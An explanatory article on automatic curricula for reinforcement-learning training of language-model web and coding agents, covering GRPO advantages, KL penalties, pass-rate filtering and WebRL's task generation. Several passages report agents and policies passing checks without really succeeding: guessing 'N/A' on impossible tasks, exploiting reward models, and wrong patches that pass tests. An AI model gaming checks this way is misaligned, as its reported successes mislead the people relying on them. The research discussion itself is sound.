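# Automatic curricula and self-generated tasks for training language-model agents

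## What is an automatic curriculum, and why would a language-model agent need one?

An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or creates training tasks for a learning system based on what the system can currently do. Here, the system is a language-model agent, which is a language model that works through a task over several steps, for example by calling tools or clicking on web pages. The agent is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a check determines which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The curriculum takes over much of the work of supplying these tasks. Most published experiments use open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and it is still largely unknown how far their results carry over to the biggest commercial systems.

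### One task, from click to reward

An agent with access to the administration pages of a mock online shop is asked, "What are the top-3 best-selling products in Jan 2023?" *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two open models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 647 tasks of this sort. At each step, the model receives the HTML text of the current page and outputs one action from a short list that includes clicking an element, typing into a field, picking from a dropdown, going back and exiting with a message. In one successful attempt at this question, the agent clicked "Reports" in the left sidebar, then the "Bestsellers" report, and continued until it could exit with an answer.

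The model in this setting is a policy, a probability distribution over the next action given the instruction, the earlier actions and the current page. The training software draws each action at random from that distribution, so two attempts at the same task can differ from the first click. A complete attempt is called a rollout. A task's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that succeed under the current policy.

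When a rollout ends, a small program inspects the result and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Individual actions, such as clicks, are not graded. WebArena, the collection of mock websites that Wei and colleagues used, has three kinds of check. One compares the agent's answer with an expected string, another compares the final web address with a target address, and the third, for tasks that change something on the site, runs a script that inspects the final state of the page.

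*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this arrangement. The older practice was to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. However, a policy under training tends to find outputs that the reward model scores highly for the wrong reasons. A verifier in the narrow sense replaces the reward model with a fixed function, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code. The term is now used more broadly, and below "verifier" means whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, including a trained judge or a vote among the model's own answers.

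### The group-relative update

The reward still has to change the policy. The most common method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the extra network and compares attempts with each other. For one task it samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives each rollout an advantage:

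$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then raises the probability of the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. Suppose eight rollouts of the bestseller task produce two successes. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With only one success in eight, that success gets about +2.65, so the rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. A clipping rule keeps each update small. At the usual setting, a token (a word fragment, the unit in which the model writes) that had probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.012.

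The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a completion's advantage as depending entirely on its value relative to other completions of the same prompt. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent then learns nothing from the rewards, even though it has made eight full attempts, each perhaps a dozen page loads long.

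If rollouts are independent and the agent's pass rate on a task is $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group have the same outcome with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of 16, this happens in about one group in 33,000 when the pass rate is 50%, but in 85% of groups when it is 1% or 99%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%.

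### The reference policy and KL divergence

Most versions of the training objective also contain a brake. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the whole objective compactly, as the expected value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the model's output, $r$ the 0-or-1 reward and $\pi_\theta$ the current policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier, frozen version of the model, usually the one that existed just before reinforcement learning began.

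KL divergence measures how far the current policy lies from the reference. One takes outputs that the current policy tends to produce, works out how much more probable each is under the current policy than under the reference, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when the current policy favors outputs that the reference almost never produced. For example, if the reference splits its clicks evenly between two buttons and the current policy picks the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. (On a uniform group, this term is the only one that still moves the policy, and it moves it back toward the reference.)

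The weight on the KL penalty, $\beta$, varies widely between projects. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Wei and colleagues used 0.001. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for a 32-billion-parameter model, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty measures distance from the previous round's model instead of the original.

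### Why a fixed set of tasks runs out

A fixed task set becomes less useful as the agent improves, because a task that the agent always solves yields only groups of rollouts with identical rewards, which contribute nothing to the update. In the *DAPO* experiments, which used about 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each, the share of problems that the model solved on every rollout kept rising during training. As a result, fewer problems contributed to each update, and the updates became noisier.

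One remedy is to write more tasks, but this takes a lot of work for agents. A mathematics problem needs only a question and a numerical answer, while a web task needs a working website in a known state, plus a reference answer, a target address or a checking script. WebArena has 812 tasks. After Wei and colleagues set aside 165 human-verified ones for testing, they had the 647 mentioned above left for training, which is few for a model that trains on thousands of rollouts.

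The whole task set can also be too hard for an agent that is just starting out. Long tasks make this worse because the reward comes only at the end, and the agent earns it only if every step goes reasonably well. As a rough illustration, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes a ten-step task without error in about 11% of rollouts. At 60% per step, the figure is 0.6%. When a rollout fails, basic GRPO gives every action in it the same negative advantage, so it penalizes nine good clicks along with a bad tenth.

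Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when they started reinforcement learning on the 3-billion-parameter model without any preparation. Its success rate was 6.1% at the start, and it performed slightly worse after training. They suspect that it produced so many malformed actions, such as commands with missing arguments, that it rarely earned a reward. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator(PAE)* (2024) reports a similar case, in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.4% and 5.8% on two of the WebArena sites. On inspection, about half of those successes were false, because the agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible and the checker had accepted the guess. With real success below 2%, there was too little reward to learn from, so the team rewrote the tasks to be easier.

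An agent can get started with either easier tasks or demonstrations. Wei and colleagues first trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded solutions, which came from a library of scripts that people had written for each type of task. This raised its success rate to 20%, and reinforcement learning on the same 647 fixed tasks then raised it to 33.9%. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also trains small vision-language models on demonstrations, in this case from a stronger open model, before training them online on live websites. So a beginner does not strictly need a curriculum if a script or a stronger model can already do the tasks. If neither can, adjusting the tasks is the main option left.

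### Three choices behind every curriculum

Any automatic curriculum needs a source of tasks, an admission filter (a test that a candidate task must pass to enter training), and a way to check attempts at the tasks. Existing methods for language models mostly fall into three families, which differ in how they handle these three parts.

The simplest kind of automatic curriculum filters a pool of human-made tasks, keeping those with intermediate pass rates. *DAPO* is the plainest example, discarding every problem whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. A second kind makes new tasks from earlier attempts. *WebRL*, for example, rewrites instructions that a web agent has failed to carry out. In a third kind, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and both learn. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles, using programming puzzles as tasks.

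| Family | Source of tasks | Which tasks are kept | Who checks the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (*DAPO*) | A fixed pool that people assembled | Those with at least one success and one failure in the group | An answer key |
| Tasks from earlier attempts (*WebRL*) | Failed instructions, rewritten to be harder or simpler | Those that a trained critic lets through | A trained judge |
| Proposer and solver (Zhao and colleagues) | The model itself, in its role as proposer | Those whose program runs without error | A Python interpreter |

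*AutoGLM* (2024), an agent project that used *WebRL* for training, had too few user tasks and expert solutions, which is the motive it gives for the second family. The third family accounts for difficulty through the proposer's reward, which is zero for any task that the solver always or never solves.

The three choices affect one another. Broadly, the more freely a method can invent tasks, the harder it is to check them. Filtering draws on a pool of tasks that already have answer keys, but it cannot add tasks, so it stops when the pool is exhausted. *WebRL* uses new web instructions that have no answer key or checking script, so it needs a trained judge, which makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting tasks to code, where running a program determines the correct answer.

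Filtering is also biased against hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, a difficult but solvable task will usually produce no successes, so the filter discards it along with the impossible ones.

It is less clear how much a growing task set improves results. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model completed 44.8% of the 165 test tasks after training on the fixed 647 tasks, compared with 42.4% for *WebRL* with its growing task set, a difference of about four tasks. But their training started from a checkpoint that the *WebRL* team had released, so some of that team's extra data also went into their model. The comparison therefore cannot show that a fixed set alone would have been enough.

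### History: curricula before language models

These ideas come from earlier work on agents in small simulated worlds. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by taking some actions and then stopping, and Bob must either undo them or repeat them from the start. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice earns $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $t_B$ and $t_A$ are the times that Bob and Alice took and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Her reward rises with Bob's time and falls with her own, so her best strategy is to find the simplest task that he cannot yet complete. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their proposer's reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI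 had two teams play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Nobody wrote tasks, because each team's new strategy became the other team's next problem. Hiders built forts, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders then locked the ramps away, which the researchers thought was the last strategy that would emerge. After 380 million games, the seekers began riding on top of boxes to reach the forts, and the hiders responded by locking every box.

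*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard a generated task should be. Mazes with randomly placed walls had little structure, and a generator rewarded only for defeating the agent built mazes with unreachable goals. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the generator for regret, which is the second agent's score minus the first agent's. Both agents fail an impossible maze, so the generator is rewarded only for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet. On a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after purely adversarial training and none after training on random mazes. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. In these mazes, the simulator scored every attempt exactly,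 and another agent's success proved that a maze could be solved. Tasks written in language lack these checks. For example, a new instruction to find the best-selling products of January 2023 may be impossible to carry out because the shop may have no sales on record for that month.

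## Why keep tasks that the agent solves only some of the time?

The argument for keeping tasks that the agent solves only some of the time is partly arithmetic, which applies to models of any size, and partly experimental. The experimental results are more mixed, and most come from mathematics problems and models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### The arithmetic of a group

Take a task with pass rate $p$ and a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is $p$. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

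$$\text{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

The rewards change the policy only when a group's results are mixed. Subtracting the chance of a uniform group from 1 gives, for $n$ rollouts,

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

*Where Groups Split* (2026) states a lemma on the probability that a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. For groups of eight, this probability is 0.99 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.57 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts raises the probability at a 10% pass rate to 0.81 but takes twice the compute.

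The expected update is larger when the reward variance is higher. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* that the expected squared length of the gradient for one task is proportional to $p(1-p)(1-1/n)$, which is largest when the agent solves the task 50% of the time. Their proof omits clipping and the KL penalty, and uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

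Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a lone success in eight attempts an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes in eight, every advantage is +1 or −1, so a lone success gets more than twice the weight of each of those four. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, and the Dr. GRPO variant removes it by dropping the division.

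It is easy to read too much into this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard tasks as getting systematically larger advantages, but that is true only of the rare rollout in each group. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, calculate the average absolute advantage with the division included. It is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which still peaks at 50%, though the peak is flatter. The formula assumes large groups. Averaging over every possible number of successes in a group of eight gives these values:

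| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average absolute advantage, without division | Average absolute advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Without the division, a task the agent solves 10% of the time provides 36% as much signal as one it solves 50% of the time, and the division raises this to 45%. At a 1% success rate, the division makes almost no difference because most groups contain no success to weight.

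Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes what training maximizes. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, raises the average pass rate when groups are large, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. On that scale, a small improvement counts about five times as much at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%.

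Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, argue for intermediate tasks in another way. They consider the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best possible policy under the penalized objective, and they state that it is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which peaks at 50%. But this inequality does not hold in general. Their own exact expression for the divergence is

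$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.04$, this gives about 11.8, while the claimed minimum is 78. The exact expression also peaks at a pass rate of about 4% for that $\beta$, which makes sense because a policy that nearly always fails has a lot left to learn. So a pass rate of 50% gives the most signal per rollout, but the policy has the most left to learn on harder tasks.

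### Discarding groups after sampling

*DAPO* calls its filter dynamic sampling. The software discards problems whose attempts all had the same result and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with new problems until the buffer holds a full batch of 512, then updates the policy.

Any benefit comes from the mixed groups that replace the discarded ones. In the *DAPO* experiments, adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 42 to 50. Four other changes had already raised plain GRPO's score from 30 to 42, so the 8-point gain is the filter's effect on an improved system. Its effect on plain GRPO might be larger or smaller.

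Bae and colleagues tested the filter on plain GRPO and tried narrower bands of pass rates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 rollouts per problem and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The average was 26.3 without a filter and 27.3 with only the uniform groups removed. Keeping only problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 gave 29.8, between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1, and between 0.4 and 0.6 gave 29.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 39.6 without a filter, 39.9 with uniform groups removed, and 41.8 with the band from 0.3 to 0.7.

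Filtering on only one side did worse than no filter, with averages from 23.8 to 25.9. Arithmetically, removing only the all-failed groups should be harmless, yet that filter scored 24.9. Bae and colleagues attribute this to a lost balance between penalizing bad attempts and reinforcing good ones. Their runs also rewarded correct format and language, so a group of wrong answers may still have carried some signal. The result could also be due to chance, because one of the five benchmarks has so few problems that a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points and the average by 0.7. The steady rise in scores as the band narrows is better evidence than the gap between any two settings.

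A narrow band of pass rates takes many rollouts to fill. With 16 rollouts per task, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps only tasks with 7, 8 or 9 successes, and even a task with a true pass rate of 50% falls in the band only 55% of the time. Bae and colleagues found that training with this band beat the best result of plain GRPO in less than half the updates, but it needed so many extra rollouts that training took longer overall. In the *DAPO* experiments, the extra sampling had little effect on total training time, partly because each round of generation had to wait for its longest responses anyway.

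Sampling tasks with low pass rates may be a heavier burden for agents. At a pass rate of 1%, it would take about a hundred rollouts to get each mixed group, meaning one with both successes and failures. With a dozen page loads per rollout, that is about 1,200 page loads.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more compute and improved the training objective but did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare. This negative result is hard to interpret because the published *DAPO* rule drops whole problems and never single responses, so either the implementation was different or the explanation is wrong.

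### Choosing tasks before sampling

Another way to save rollouts is to guess which tasks will give mixed results before attempting them. Chen and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each difficulty level or problem type is one machine, or arm, and each has a score $Q$ that starts at zero. At each training step, the software:

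1. picks categories at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, and draws problems from them
2. runs the model on those problems and updates the policy as usual
3. computes the average absolute advantage $r$ for each category it drew
4. replaces that category's score with $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)Q$.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the software favors the highest-scoring category, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly old results lose influence. Suppose three categories have pass rates of 95%, 50% and 2%. Their scores settle near 0.44, 1.00 and 0.28, and at a temperature of 0.5 the software picks them about 21%, 64% and 15% of the time. As the model improves, the 50% category becomes easier and its score falls, so the software picks harder problems more often. Every category still has some chance of being picked, so the software can detect when a hard one has become useful.

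Chen and colleagues trained models on the three easiest levels of several puzzles and tested them on the hardest. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the bandit than with random order. Its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.2% on Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and from 28.5% to 34.5% on a logic puzzle. The gains were less consistent for the 7-billion-parameter model, which improved from 32.1% to 35.5% on the logic puzzle but did slightly worse than with random order on Countdown and on a pattern puzzle. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle harder problems and so needs less guidance.

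Training on tasks in a fixed order from easy to hard often worked worse than training on them in random order. On the hardest level of Countdown, the smaller model scored only 32.1% with the fixed order. So a curriculum that looks sensible can do harm if it doesn't adapt to the model's progress.

The bandit needs predefined categories, and its reward measures how strongly training pushes the model to change, which may differ from how much the model learns. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses a similar bandit but rewards each difficulty level according to how far validation accuracy has risen above its recent average. This reward tracks learning more closely, but it requires regular validation tests.

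Sun and colleagues make the prediction for each question separately. They sample 256 reference questions from the training set and measure the current model's failure rate on each. A small network converts each remaining question into a vector and estimates its difficulty as a weighted average of the reference questions' failure rates, in which similar questions count more. If the model keeps failing a reference question on inverse trigonometry, the estimate for a related question will also be high. They then favor questions with a predicted failure rate near 50%.

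A second technique, rollout replay, also saves computation. Only half of each batch consists of new rollouts. The rest comes from a buffer of recent mixed groups, with a correction for the slightly older policy that produced them. In six combinations of model and dataset, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the two techniques together reached the final accuracy of plain GRPO in 23% to 62% less time. Predicted difficulty correlated with actual difficulty at 0.70 to 0.78, which is good enough to avoid many useless groups. But the comparison covers only 60 training steps, so it is evidence of faster training and provides little evidence about whether the model would end up better after a long run.

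### What model builders do

Descriptions of open training projects from 2025 and 2026 mostly report filtering tasks before training starts. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models for physics olympiads, ran a 30-billion-parameter model 72 times on each problem, removed problems the model solved more than 70% of the time, and lowered this cutoff later in training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times each on every item and dropped items that the weak model solved consistently. In some of the suspicious cases, the weak model had matched a supplied answer that was wrong, perhaps because it had memorized the error from earlier training data.

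Measuring pass rates with web-search rollouts is too expensive, so *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) used a substitute for web questions. A large model answered each question 32 times without searching, and the project kept only questions that it got right less than 30% of the time. A low score shows that the answer is hard to recall, but not that the agent has a reasonable chance of finding it. For other questions, the project ran the agent's own starting checkpoint and stopped as soon as the outcome was clear, since a single success proves that the pass rate is above zero. During training, it filtered the remaining data again with newer checkpoints.

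*WebRL* also uses a band, but on scores from its trained critic, and keeps new tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75. For software agents, *SWE-Master* (2026) estimated the difficulty of each programming issue from 3 to 12 attempts, but used the estimates to select demonstrations for imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for agent tasks that catch faults a pass rate cannot detect. They removed tasks whose verifier demanded something the instruction never mentioned, tasks whose answer someone could guess from the prompt alone, and tasks an agent could pass by leaving the environment unchanged.

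### Noise in the measured pass rate

A pass rate based on eight rollouts is a rough estimate. A task with a true pass rate of 50% will have a measured rate outside the 30% to 70% range about 29% of the time. A task with a true pass rate of 10% will produce no successes 43% of the time, which makes it look impossible.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested whether two separate measurements would produce the same list of hard problems, defined as those with a pass rate of 10% or less. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1,023 mathematics problems, and calculated agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242. Most of the disagreement between training runs came from sampling, since measuring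 one unchanged model twice, with 32 rollouts each time, reproduced about 81% of it.

The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how the filter uses it. Dynamic sampling drops only groups that had nothing to contribute, and the problem can come up again later, so a wrong estimate wastes little more than those rollouts. A filter that runs once before training can permanently remove a useful problem. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward during the training runs that Chakma and colleagues studied, the model solved 116 at least once when given 128 attempts.

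### Faulty checks

A task's pass rate can also fall within the target band through luck alone. An agent that guesses at random on four-option questions passes 25% of the time, which is inside most bands, even if it knows nothing about the subject. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, so it can strongly reinforce a single lucky one.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that reject correct fixes in SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming issues in which hidden tests decide whether an agent's patch succeeds. They had two commercial language models inspect each test and flag those that might reject a correct fix. They counted a flagged test as faulty only if it actually rejected an alternative fix that followed the issue. One such test called a private function that the issue never mentioned.

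When a 9-billion-parameter model failed a task in all eight attempts, the task itself was often broken. Of these tasks, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. The exact numbers depend on the judgment of language models, but human labels from another project showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. For one issue, adding a sentence with the missing requirement raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight.

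Dropping tasks with a pass rate of zero did not help in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the model with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks. In one set, they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved, and the resulting agents scored no higher than those trained on the original set. Another set contained tasks that had passed the audit and matched the original set in difficulty. Agents trained on it scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

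The arithmetic of mixed groups accounts for the difference. The broken tasks that the model never solved almost never changed the policy, because every rollout in the group failed. The broken tasks that it sometimes solved did change it, and they supplied about a fifth of the mixed groups whether or not the filter was in place. (The original set had already been limited to 15% never-solved tasks, compared with 54% in the full pool. On the full pool, the filter would at least have saved more computing time.)

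About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were demonstrably wrong, and the share was at least 19% at every level of difficulty. So when only one of eight attempts at a task passes, the attempt that training reinforces most strongly may well be wrong. It is unclear how much this matters, because adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference to the agents' final scores.

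### Tasks too hard to enter the band

Filtering tends to remove hard tasks, which can deprive an agent of the practice it needs to solve them. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses this with adaptive sampling, which gives hard tasks more rollouts so that a rare success is more likely to appear. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct responses to hard problems.

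Some evidence suggests that tasks near the lower edge are worth this effort. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on sets that included progressively harder problems. Performance almost always improved as long as the base model could occasionally solve the added problems. Training on problems that it persistently failed sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it. Chakma and colleagues found that performance on problems that earlier work had called unlearnable did improve during training, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

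*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard tasks steadily raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would solve a problem the base model could not. However, the models gradually lost the ability to solve easy problems, and average accuracy fell. A task that yields no gradient because the model always solves it may therefore be worth bringing back later, to check that the model can still solve it.

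When every attempt at a task fails, there are no successes to give more weight to, so the training signal has to come from somewhere else. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several ways to provide that signal for models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. One method penalizes wrong answers more when the model is confident in them. Others train on solutions from a stronger model. At both sizes, training on these solutions improved scores on image tasks but lowered them on text and video. The paper's own method, which changes the prompt instead of the training objective, scored higher than all of them.

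## How are new tasks made from what the agent has just attempted?

A task that an agent fails every time gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but it shows where the agent is weak. Some curricula therefore build new tasks from failed ones. *WebRL*, a 2024 project at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, did this for open models with 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters. The agents practiced in WebArena, which contains a mock forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages.

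### One phase of WebRL

Training starts with imitation. WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up edition of WebArena, supplies 1,186 training instructions, each with a recorded solution and a checking program. The model learns to copy the solutions and then attempts the same instructions itself. The recorded solutions go into a replay buffer, a store of past successes, and the instructions that the model failed go into a failure set. Eight phases of reinforcement learning follow, and each one runs like this:

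1. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, receives instructions from the failure set as examples and writes new ones.
2. A critic, which is a network that estimates the chance of success from a given page, scores each new instruction at its starting page. The software keeps those that score between 0.05 and 0.75.
3. GPT-4o compares the remaining instructions with a list of things the websites cannot do and discards the impossible ones.
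4. Once 500 instructions have passed, the agent attempts them.
5. A trained judge decides whether each attempt succeeded.
6. The policy and the critic train on the new attempts and on selected past successes. New successes then join the replay buffer, and newly failed instructions join the failure set.

In step 1, GPT-4o is prompted to write tasks that are more diverse than the examples but about as difficult. It is also told to reuse the product names, places and usernames in the examples, so that tasks are less likely to refer to things the website does not contain. Nothing in the prompt makes tasks harder from one phase to the next, so any rise in difficulty has to come from the rest of the loop. As the agent improves, easy instructions score above 0.75 and are filtered out, while its latest failures provide harder examples.

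Some of the new tasks were easier than the ones that inspired them. For example, one rewritten request for figures from the best-sellers report specified a yearly interval, which removed an ambiguity, and the agent could then complete the task. Others were more complex, such as comparing the largest pending orders with the largest completed orders over a 14-month period.

The critic's band selects tasks of intermediate difficulty using a prediction, without trial rollouts. The prediction can be wrong about impossible tasks, because a request that the website cannot fulfill may closely resemble one that it can. Step 3 is meant to address this problem. The *WebRL* team read generated tasks by hand, noted which ones could not work, and wrote rules for GPT-4o based on their findings. According to these rules, the map site cannot report the weather or book a hotel, and the shop's administration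 pages cannot email order details to a customer.

The judge in step 5 is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the last page, and an attempt counts as a success if the judge gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". The team trained it on 12,200 examples from the training tasks and rewritten versions of them, and labeled each attempt with the checking program for its task. Its accuracy was 80.8% on the test tasks and 79.4% on 100 attempts that people had labeled. Three judges built on GPT-4 scored between 70% and 74%.

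A judge that is 80% accurate still approves many false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose the agent solves 20 tasks out of 100, and the judge is wrong one time in five on both successes and failures. It approves 16 of the 20 successes, but also 16 of the 80 failures, so half of the approved attempts are failures. The judge's actual errors may be less evenly divided between the two. False successes also enter the replay buffer, so they can influence training again in later phases.

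### How a phase changes the policy

*WebRL* uses the critic instead of GRPO's comparison between attempts at the same task. If $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the chance of success at page $s$, $s'$ is the next page, and $R$ is the judge's final verdict of 1 or 0, the advantage of an intermediate action is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s') - V(s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R - V(s)\big)$$

The first half measures whether the action improved the agent's chance of success, and the second half measures how the whole attempt turned out. Suppose a click raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. If the attempt succeeds, the click's advantage is 0.5. If a later mistake makes the attempt fail, the advantage is 0, so training leaves the good click roughly as likely as before. Basic GRPO would penalize the click as much as the mistake. This benefit depends on how accurate the critic is.

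The update also limits how far the policy can move in one phase. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy from the end of the previous phase. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ toward that reference, the best possible policy has a simple property: for every action, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio equals the advantage. Training therefore minimizes the squared gap between the two:

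$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s, I)} - A(s, a, I)\right)^2\right]$$

where $a$ is the action and $I$ the instruction. For the click with an advantage of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 1, the target is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 times the click's probability under the previous policy. If the current policy has already gone past that, the update pulls it back. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the target would be about 148 times the old probability, which is hardly a limit at all. Because the reference moves forward at each phase, the penalty restricts the change within a phase but not the total change over all eight.

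The formula can use attempts by older versions of the policy, so training can include past successes from a replay buffer. These help the agent retain skills that the current phase's 500 tasks may not exercise. *WebRL* selects past actions by perplexity, which is 1 when the policy would produce exactly that text with 100% probability and higher when the text is less likely. It keeps actions with perplexities between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which means that the policy gives their tokens a typical probability of between 50% and 95%. The past data can be at most twice the size of the new data.

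The team tested this selection rule during the first phase. The success rate on the test tasks was 31.5% with the chosen range, 29.1% with the whole buffer, 27.9% with only the most familiar actions, and 23.0% with only the least familiar ones. The chosen range and the whole buffer differ by only about four tasks, so the evidence for avoiding unfamiliar actions is stronger than the evidence for the exact range.

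The replay buffer also allowed a stronger KL penalty. In one-phase tests without replay, performance fell when $\beta$ was very small or at least 1. With replay, performance stayed high even at larger values. A $\beta$ of 0.01 did badly with or without replay, which the team attributes to overfitting on the current phase's data.

### What the curriculum contributed

The test set consists of 165 human-verified WebArena-Lite tasks. The strongest comparison method was DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method for agents that control devices. The team adapted it to WebArena and trained it on a fixed set of tasks.

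| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Imitation | 20.6% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| DigiRL, fixed tasks | 30.3% | 31.5% | not reported |
| *WebRL* | 42.4% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

(For the 70-billion-parameter model, the abstract in the *WebRL* conference proceedings gives 47.3%, a difference of three tasks.)

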